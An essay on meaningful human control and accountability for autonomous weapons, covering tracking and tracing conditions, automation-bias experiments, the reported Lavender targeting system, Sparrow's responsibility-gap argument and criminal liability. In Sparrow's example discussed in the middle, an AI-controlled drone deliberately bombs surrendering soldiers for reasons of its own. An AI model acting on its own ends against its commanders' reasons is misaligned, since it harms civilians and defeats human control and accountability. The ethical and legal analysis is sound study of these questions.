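*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and from this derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

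The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants no attack if children are present. The sensors track this fact if they would detect children when children are there and report none when there are none. The weapon as a whole must then hold fire when it detects them.

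A run of correct results doesn't prove tracking. One of their examples is software that told wolves from huskies in every new photograph, but did so by looking for snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in it. A husky in the snow would have fooled it. On this account, a weapon that depends on such a shortcut is outside human control even while it is hitting the right targets, so robustness becomes part of control. (Their military example is shakier. They describe a British Goalkeeper gun mistaking an Argentine missile for a friendly one in the Falklands war, but the Royal Navy fitted the Goalkeeper only after that war.)

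**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

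The condition requires one person both to understand the weapon and to accept responsibility for its use. If the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but think its use is the army's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though the programmers and the commander together have all the necessary understanding.

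The account also separates control from good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon serves the commander's reasons, and the commander knows it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this attack is under meaningful human control. This odd-sounding conclusion seems right, because otherwise war criminals could plead that they had lost control of their weapons. Control therefore can't replace the other criteria for trustworthy AI.

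The system has to respond to the relevant reasons in enough situations, and the main difficulty is measuring whether it does. The two philosophers say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, took a more practical approach. They locate the core problem in the fact that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the strike. They propose a combination of three kinds of measure:

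- Limits on the weapon: which targets and tasks it is for, how long and over what area it operates, how large its effects are, and how it can be deactivated or fail safely.
- Control of the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Human supervision: letting the user watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The legal aim is for the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires. Boulanin and colleagues add that more may be needed on ethical grounds, especially for weapons used against people.

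An inspector can check most of these measures without knowing what a commander was thinking. The measures can also partly replace one another. If jamming makes supervision impossible, for example, a commander can limit the weapon to a smaller area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same principle for driverless cars, where a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. But there is no formula for how much of one measure makes up for the absence of another, so two armies could apply the same list and reach very different results.

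### The official phrases compared

Governments have mostly preferred vaguer terms. Scharre (2023) describes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the American directive, as a centrepiece of the country's position at the UN, and notes that the 2023 revision kept it. The rival phrase in the UN drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Judgement and control can each exist without the other. A general who thinks carefully about an attack exercises judgement, but has no control if nobody can limit or stop the weapon once it is released. A bored operator who doesn't understand the display exercises no judgement, even though a working off switch gives them some control.

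Taken alone, the American phrase would therefore permit a weapon with no limits on its area or duration if a commander had judged that acceptable, although the directive's testing rules would be a separate obstacle. The UN phrase would forbid such a weapon because some control has to remain, and so would Article 36's version. Britain's similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is looser than the UN's because almost any task counts as involvement. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the British position's recognition that there is a limit but complained about the lack of detail.

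The UN phrase in turn permits things that Article 36 would forbid. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes control a weapon indirectly, before it selects a target. On the last day of the talks in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, Turkey said it understood one paragraph on human control to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could launch a group of munitions into a large approved area and let them make a dozen separate strikes. Article 36 would object if each strike needed its own assessment.

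Article 36's original three elements don't include a way of stopping an attack, so a munition that nobody can recall could satisfy them if it were sent against one well-studied target. The UN phrase might not permit the same attack in a busy town, where a government could argue that the context calls for a way to abort.

A phrase that lets the required level of human control vary with context could allow for none at all. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that a few participants at a consultation in January 2026 wanted the text to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control. The American phrase has the same weakness.

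### Three reasons for requiring control

**Lawful judgement in context.** Article 36 objected to the British Ministry of Defence's idea that software might one day "solve" the problem of proportionality. The law doesn't specify how much expected civilian harm is excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement about the particular attack. This is a strong reason to put a person in charge, but not proof that the person must approve every shot. Before a missile attack, a ship's captain can judge that firing at fast objects over empty sea will be lawful for the next ten minutes. Whether each shot needs approval depends on how long such a judgement stays valid, which may be hours in a desert and seconds in a street.

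Article 36 also makes an argument that would apply even to software with perfect judgement. The law of war gets its force from people who could break its rules but repeatedly choose to follow them. A machine that can only comply makes no such choice, and nobody would want to build one that was free to break the rules. But the commander who sends the machine still makes this choice, so the argument works only if the commander's decision has become too remote from the attack to count as such a choice.

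Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A government can declare that the commander is always responsible, and some forms of legal liability work this way, requiring only a fairly simple causal link. But criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blame without these conditions may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The need for accountability therefore supports control by someone who understood the weapon and could have acted differently, though that person need not be watching when it fires.

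Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes decisions about life and death as a power previously reserved for humans. On this view, something is wrong with a machine making these decisions even when it chooses correctly and a commander is ready to take the blame.

Artillery is an obvious difficulty, because a crew shelling a trench kills soldiers nobody has considered as individuals. A defender can answer that someone decided to shell that trench at that moment. With weapon C, the drone that selects people in a town, nobody decides on a particular street or man. The two cases do differ, but only in degree. This reason for human control also hardly supports controlling weapon A, whose usual targets have nobody inside.

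### Whether a human in the loop controls anything

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve each target. Article 36 (2015) insisted that approval must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Experiments on automation bias show how easily people follow a computer's instructions without exercising their own judgment.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the instruments. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the other instruments contradicted it.

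Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

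This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more credulous than no course would. The evidence is indirect, because the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to the one in question. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilian victims to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image came back without its mark, and they had to say which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the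 time, but their final answers were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

Trained soldiers may do better, or they may do worse after a month of correct advice from the machine. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their system too much, partly because of their training. Some of the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and believed something about the airliner that their own computers contradicted. Operators need to know when to overrule the machine, which is much harder to teach than either trust or suspicion.

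The most serious allegations about human approval in a real war concern Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed officers to rely on the list.

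One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officer said the human contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Confirming that each target is a man would remove any women among them but none of the men. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

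Israel's military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions of international law.

Part of the disagreement could be about rules versus practice, since a rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that anyone spent more than 20 seconds on it. But the two sides also contradict each other about what the software does, and outsiders can't see the approval records that might settle the question. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous.

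If the accounts are true, the officers using Lavender had less meaningful control than a captain has over a ship's gun that fires by itself, even though Lavender was formally a decision-support system and a human approved every target. The officers took the positive action that Article 36 asks for but lacked the information needed for meaningful control. A law requiring only a human decision before each strike would have permitted Lavender's use but prohibited the gun.

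### The three weapons under each account

The table shows how the four accounts would probably judge each weapon. Defenders of the accounts might disagree with some of these judgments, which apply general principles to specific weapons.

| Account | Weapon A (ship's gun) | Weapon B (radar hunter) | Weapon C (drone hunting people in a town) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: control over individual attacks | Yes, if one wave of missiles counts as one attack | Only against a site the commander has studied | No |
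| Horowitz and Scharre: informed decision, tested weapon, trained operator | Yes | Yes, if the commander knows the weapon and the area | Probably not |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | Yes, over open sea | No, if civilians may be near the radar | No |
| Boulanin and colleagues: limits, environment, supervision | Yes | Depends on how tight the limits are | No |

They disagree about B because they look for control in different places. Suppose an army sends B into a valley with three farms to find a mobile radar. B has two hours to search, and nobody can recall it.

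Horowitz and Scharre could accept this, because the commander knows how B behaves, has maps of the farms and makes a conscious decision that the risk is lawful. Article 36 would probably not accept it, because the commander can't know which object B will attack or why, and so lacks part of the required information.

Tracking is the condition B most clearly fails. The commander has a reason to hold fire if a family is standing beside the radar, but B senses only radio signals, so it would dive whether or not the family was there. It fails to respond to the commander's reason even if the strike harms no one. The same munition might pass over an empty desert, where that reason would never come up. Boulanin and colleagues would ask the commander to shorten the search, shrink the area or get people out of the farms first, and would then judge B by the remaining risk.

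Weapon C fails because nobody can foresee whom it will meet, its environment can't be cleared of people, and its software would have to respond to surrender, injury and fear. It is easiest to defend under Horowitz and Scharre's account, because a commander might claim to have made an informed decision. But given present evidence about such software, it is hard to see what information could assure that commander that the attacks would be lawful.

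### Control exercised before launch

An autonomous weapon can be acceptable if people can exercise enough control before launch, but not if they must decide close to the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a dispute over which kind of control is needed. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, because they will then use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. In his view, commanders who use it elsewhere are clearly to blame. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against these weapons, insists that a human must decide near the time of each attack.

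The two philosophers agree with Roorda on the principle, since people control many things from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider first: the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether it needs extra supervision, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A busy general may not know all this, even if a procedure requires it.

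Limiting the area and duration of B's search can greatly reduce the chance that it encounters something it would wrongly attack. Suppose such objects appear at random in an area of 100 square kilometres, on average once every ten hours. If B searches the whole area for two hours, the expected number of these objects is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. If B searches only 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes, the area is 25 times smaller and the time 8 times shorter. The expected number is then 200 times lower, at 0.001, and the chance of at least one falls to about 0.1%.

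Tight limits also make B less likely to find a radar. If the radar is equally likely to be anywhere in the 100 square kilometres, a search of 4 of them has a 4% chance of covering it. Such limits are therefore practical only when the commander already has a good idea of where the target is. B is still useful against a radar that moves around within a known area, but much less useful for roaming over enemy territory in search of targets.

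The calculation also assumes that the commander knows how often protected objects appear and that nobody puts them there on purpose. These assumptions can fail if an enemy installs a decoy transmitter on a clinic or a battle sends refugees into the valley. A short time limit helps in both cases because the commander's information has less time to become wrong. Limits on the type of target help less than they seem to, since they don't control who is near the targets B attacks.

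Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* urges experts to trace the human judgement embedded in a weapon throughout its development. Engineers make important choices, such as how close a match must be before B dives. But an engineer who sets that threshold five years before a war knows nothing about the three farms. Design choices can therefore support a commander's judgement but can't replace it.

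Control before launch can therefore be enough, but only under fairly narrow conditions. The commander needs recent information about the area and an accurate idea of how the weapon fails. The search must end before that information is out of date, and the target must be of a kind whose status doesn't change during the search. The weapon must also stop by itself when it reaches a limit. Weapon A meets these conditions over open sea, and its crew can also intervene. B can meet them against a radar in a small, recently surveyed area without civilians. C can't meet them under any limit on time or area, because a person can surrender within a second and stop being a lawful target.

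## Human accountability for what the weapon does

If weapon C, the drone that selects people in a town, kills a family, four kinds of accountability might follow:

- Moral responsibility: someone can fairly be blamed for the deaths, or at least has to justify the decision that led to them.
- Criminal liability: a court can punish a person, normally only one who had a guilty state of mind.
- State responsibility: a state has broken an international obligation and owes reparation.
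- Civil compensation: relatives can get money from a state or a company, sometimes without proving fault.

Compensation, legal liability and criminal trials can each exist without the others. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it accepted no legal liability, and nobody went on trial.

A responsibility gap arises when someone should answer for a harm but no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers have mostly debated whether autonomous weapons create a moral gap. A legal gap could exist even without a moral one, because courts need proof of a particular state of mind before they punish anyone.

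### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the best-known version of the argument that there is a moral gap. He imagines a drone, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that this was no targeting error. The AI understood the situation and had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

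1. A war is just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. We can't justly hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. We can't justly hold the commanding officer responsible either.
4. Nor can we hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks we owe it to an enemy, at the least, that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

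Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the buyer took on the responsibility by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a harder case, because we hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon chooses its own targets, since the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that other people take seriously, and no existing machine comes close to that. A machine that did suffer like this would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put one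 person at risk instead of another.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates this kind of argument from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments, which depend on circumstances. If Sparrow is right, using such a weapon is wrong even for a careful army with a good cause.

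However, the argument covers fewer weapons than it seems to. Sparrow grants that if "autonomous" only means that people can't always predict what a weapon will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commanding officer is responsible. He puts the autonomous weapons of his day in this group. Weapons A and B, the ship's gun and the radar-hunting munition, surely belong there too, and so does C, on present evidence. If C mistakes a water pipe for a rifle, it has misclassified an image and isn't pursuing ends of its own. So by Sparrow's standard, the officer who launched C can be morally responsible, provided the officer knew roughly how often it goes wrong, as a gunner knows how widely shells scatter.

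### Replies to Sparrow

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the idea that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war. They begin with the example of a bridge, which engineers have to build to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. An official inspects it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. Its "tolerance level" is how reliable it ought to be. If it collapses in ordinary conditions because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. But if a once-in-300-years rainfall sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

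On Simpson and Müller's account, a government would set the tolerance level for an autonomous weapon, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the stated limits. Anyone who failed to do so would be to blame for the resulting deaths. There could still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

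But those civilians never agreed to the risk, and the attacker's soldiers get much of the benefit. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11 but raise the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which seems unfair. Another would remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the rest, so about 10 would die and nobody's risk would rise. They think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy, which civilians would have no good reason to refuse.

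This is a good answer if the risk falls over the whole war, but a lower error rate per attack doesn't guarantee that. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 1 of every 200 raids and can manage 50 raids, which gives an expected 0.25 wrongful attacks. C goes wrong only once in 1,000 launches, but it's cheap enough to launch 500 times. That gives an expected 0.5 wrongful attacks, so the town faces twice the risk even though C has a fifth of the soldiers' error rate.

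Simpson and Müller also reject the comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them kill. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for those killings. More generally, anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and so responsible for the results. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Sparrow's third premise, because it makes the weapon's unreliability a reason for blame rather than an excuse.

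Other philosophers argue that commanders are responsible because of what they control. Suppose you control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if you gave the order and wouldn't otherwise. A commander who sends C into a town then controls whether the town faces the risk of an attack, but not whether C kills this particular family, since on a slightly different evening it might have attacked someone else or nobody. Similarly, a murderer whose machine kills one of two captives at random controls that one of them will die but not which, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

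This shows that the commander has to answer for taking the risk, though not that the commander deserves blame. A mountain rescue leader who loses a ranger in a failed attempt must explain the decision, even if it was right. Whether a risk was reasonable depends on how large it was, so a commander needs to know the size of the risk, not just that machines sometimes make mistakes.

Another proposal, the "moral gambit", would let people accept responsibility in advance. Designers, developers and users who know that a weapon may do something unpredictable would agree to take the blame if it does. They would have to be well informed and free to refuse, so holding a certain rank wouldn't count as agreement. This removes some of the unfairness to the officer. But its proponents allow it only for non-lethal weapons, because lethal ones would gamble with other people's lives. For C, the proposal is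 therefore closer to an argument for a ban than to a solution.

Few people dispute the fourth premise for today's machines, although The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses whether punishing a robot could make sense.

### A family killed by weapon C

Suppose an army uses C to look for groups of people who move quickly and carry long objects. At dusk, a family of four hurries home with irrigation pipes, and C kills them all. Tests before the war had shown that 1 launch in 1,000 ends in an attack on people who aren't fighters. This was the 500th launch, and nobody had noticed a mistake in the first 499.

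| Who | What they knew | What they could control | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The test results, and that the training pictures came from other towns | Training data; how close a match C needs before it attacks | Competent work and honest reports of failures |
| Manufacturer | The same, plus complaints from other customers | The design and the warnings to the buyer | A weapon that meets the contract, with its known faults disclosed |
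| Operator | The error rate from a briefing | The launch, and an abort if the video link works | Staying within the limits; stopping an attack on people who look like civilians |
| Commander | The error rate, the number of launches and reports about the town | The place, the hours, the target description, and whether to use C at all | Feasible precautions, a judgement on proportionality, and supervision |
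| State | What its officials and officers knew | Purchase, legal review, training and rules of use | Compliance with humanitarian law, and reparation for breaches |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Two relevant war crimes are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. The United States, Russia, China and Israel haven't joined the Statute, so national courts matter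 more for their forces.

A programmer who secretly trained the weapon to attack civilians during a war would be guilty of a war crime, but one who made an ordinary mistake is unlikely to be. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) points to the distance in time and place between a developer's work and the deaths. Courts usually deal with such distance by asking what the developer could have foreseen, but they may be unable to tell if the software is opaque. A programmer who hid bad test results could still face charges under some national laws.

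The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it can't try the manufacturer. The relatives could sue the manufacturer, but American law, for example, generally protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. Disclosing the fault moves the responsibility to the buyer, much as in Sparrow's argument.

The operator believed that C would attack fighters, and this honest mistake rules out the intent to attack civilians. Bo notes that it is even disputed whether the attack was the operator's act, because the lawyer Paola Gaeta doubts whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of the person who launched it.

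It would be different if the operator had watched the video for ten seconds, seen two small children and done nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes earlier work by Bo on this problem, with the example of a weapon meant for a tank that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. One obstacle, according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), is that a failure to act seems to be punishable only for crimes defined by their result. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, whereas the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. The operator's inaction may therefore be easier to punish under a national law that follows the Protocol.

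Bo expects that as people move from carrying out attacks to supervising them, they will be held liable mainly for failing to act. That would give armies a bad incentive to show operators less, because an operator without a video link can't be guilty of ignoring what it would have shown.

**The commander** faces a lower threshold for liability in one respect. Under Article 28 of the Statute, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But command responsibility requires an underlying crime, as Rethinking SLIC explains. A machine can't have the guilty mind such a crime requires, and in this case the operator didn't have one either. Article 28 would apply if operators had been deliberately using C against civilians and the commander had ignored it. Otherwise,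 prosecutors have to show that the commander personally had the necessary intent.

The state is easier to hold responsible. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers launched C, and what soldiers do on duty counts as the state's own conduct, even if they exceed their orders. The state can be responsible even if nobody intended the deaths, unless the particular rule requires intent.

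The family's death doesn't prove a breach by itself, because the law allows for reasonable mistakes. Sending C over streets where people were walking home from the fields might well breach the duty to take precautions, and the state would then owe full reparation. The surviving relatives usually can't enforce that obligation themselves. Foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

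### Whether recklessness covers a known error rate

The chance of a wrongful strike is 0.1% on each launch. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in all 500 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Over 3,000 launches it rises to 95%. Nobody intends the wrongful strikes, but a commander who plans 3,000 launches can be almost sure that some civilians will die.

That sounds close to being aware that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. It probably still isn't a war crime under the Rome Statute. The commander directs each launch at fighters, and lawyers usually judge excessive harm one attack at a time. If a wrongful strike kills four people on average, the expected harm is 0.004 deaths per launch, which almost any real military advantage would outweigh. Over 3,000 launches it adds up to 12 deaths, but a court might not count all 12 in judging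 any single attack.

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Some courts have accepted it as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Under that standard, a commander's guilt depends heavily on the reason for using C. If a mortar crew was shelling a market and nothing else could reach it, many people would think a 1 in 1,000 risk justified. If C was flying a routine patrol that soldiers could have done more safely, or if the commander knew that nobody had checked the error rate in this town, a charge of recklessness would be much more plausible.

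The accused must also have been aware of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article in which Bo concluded that even this lower standard would often not be met when humans and machines work together, partly because autonomy changes what people perceive. An operator who has seen 499 launches without a known mistake may have stopped thinking about the risk. Automation bias would then help the defence, even though it also makes the deaths more likely. A negligence standard would cover this operator, but negligence is rarely enough for a war crime conviction.

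Recklessness therefore covers the worst cases but not many ordinary ones. It also gives armies some incentive not to measure error rates, since a commander can't consciously disregard an error rate that the army never measured.

### The UN principle on human responsibility

Under the UN guiding principles of 2019, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is useful because it means an officer cannot excuse a death simply by blaming the drone.

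But the principle that humans remain responsible leaves open which human is responsible, what state of mind makes that person guilty and which court would hear the case. The programmer, the manufacturer, the operator and the commander could all endorse it and then blame one another. If none of them knew enough to deserve blame, the principle doesn't make any of them culpable.

States could strengthen the principle of human accountability by making it a condition for fielding a weapon. They would first have to identify someone who meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires understanding both the weapon and one's own responsibility for it. If they couldn't find such a person, they would keep the weapon out of service. Without such a rule, states that endorse the principle are mostly declaring the accountability gap closed without closing it.

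### Human Rights Watch and the comparison with soldiers

In a 2015 report with Harvard's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch made the fullest case that the gap is real. It argued that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability, for much the same reasons as in the case of the family. No-fault compensation, it said, would give victims money but no judgement that anyone had done wrong. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report found no plausible way to close the gap and called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2025 report, which also covered policing, that the same gap would violate the human right to a remedy.

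Heller (2023), a lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, replies that soldiers' mistakes also go unpunished. A soldier who destroys a car honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He thinks the accountability gap would matter only if it were larger for autonomous weapons than for human soldiers, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

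Recent wars support his point about impunity. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe an American air strike in 2015 that killed 42 staff and patients at a hospital in Afghanistan, and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The military disciplined some of those involved in the hospital strike, but nobody faced criminal charges over either attack. Hathaway and Khan nevertheless find significant evidence that some "mistakes" are criminal, and that states as well as individuals have a duty to prevent certain ones.

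Whether the gap would be larger depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 80 by honest mistake and 20 in crimes such as revenge killings. Drones in their place might wrongly kill 40, all by mistake. The share of deaths for which nobody is guilty would rise from 80% to 100%, but the number of such deaths would fall from 80 to 40. Heller can point to the lower number and Human Rights Watch to the higher share. For civilians, the number surely matters more, provided that the drones do make fewer mistakes.

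Bo objects to comparing human errors with machine errors. Armed forces mostly combine people and software, so it's often impossible to tell whether a person or the software made an error, and there are no good statistics on human errors to compare with. She also doesn't accept that the present gap in accountability is inevitable. Software adds steps to an already long chain of decisions, in which the intelligence staff can blame the commander's demands and the commander can blame the intelligence, until everyone feels innocent.

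She also warns of the opposite danger. As aircraft became more automated, pilots were still held responsible for accidents even though they controlled less and less of the flight. After C kills a family, an army under pressure might likewise blame a junior operator who had little influence over the outcome. That would look like accountability, but it would be unfair to the operator and would not fix the cause of the error.

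### Proposed repairs

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and isn't inherent in the technology. If so, institutions can close it, at least in part.

One proposal is strict liability, under which a state would pay for everyone its autonomous weapons wrongly killed, whether or not anyone was at fault. Relatives wouldn't have to show why the weapon's software targeted their family, which they could probably never do. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

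The financial incentive might be weak, however. At $500,000 per death, the state would owe $2 million for the family, but if one launch in 1,000 resulted in such a strike, the average would be only $2,000 per launch. If each drone costs $20,000, an army could treat the payments as a modest running cost. The state could also avoid paying by declaring that the dead were fighters. A fair scheme would therefore presume that the dead were civilians unless the state produced records showing otherwise, which would also give the state a reason to keep records.

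The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed a broader system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof, whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody has to compensate civilians for harm that was lawful and unintended. Under her proposal, states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. It would cover harm caused by human soldiers as well as by autonomous weapons, so it largely answers Heller. The relatives would get the same compensation whether a pilot or a drone had made the mistake.

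The obstacle is political, since governments that wouldn't keep the word "reliable" in a non-binding text are unlikely to agree to pay compensation for lawful attacks. Even with compensation, the victims' relatives wouldn't learn who made the decision or why, an explanation Sparrow thought they were owed.

A designated responsible commander could be required to confirm in writing before each mission that the weapon suits the place and the target, and to answer for that decision afterwards. Making this officer guilty of every wrongful death would be the injustice that Sparrow warned about. It would be fairer to create an offence for failures within the officer's control, such as launching without recent information about the area or exceeding the tested limits. The officer would need access to the full test results and the authority to refuse a mission without damage to their career.

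This could work well for weapon A, since a ship's captain already answers for the gun and can know its limits. It could work for B when one commander chooses the area, the time and the type of radar. An officer could also sign for C, but nobody has yet shown how often C would mistake civilians for fighters in a particular town. A conscientious officer would have to refuse, and one who signed anyway would accept responsibility for a risk of unknown size.

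## Arguments that autonomous weapons cannot be trustworthy in principle

Some critics think no measurement could show that weapon C, the drone that hunts people in a town, is trustworthy, even if someone one day measures how often it mistakes civilians for fighters. In a report quoted by The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the Red Cross separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from ethical objections that are "independent of technological capability".

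A single trustworthy autonomous weapon would refute the claim that none can be trustworthy. The obvious candidate is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

### The control dilemma

1. Either people control which targets a weapon attacks, or they don't.
2. If they do, the weapon isn't autonomous.
3. If they don't, nobody can foresee its attacks or fairly answer for them, so it fails the criteria of predictability and accountability.
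4. Therefore no weapon is both autonomous and trustworthy.

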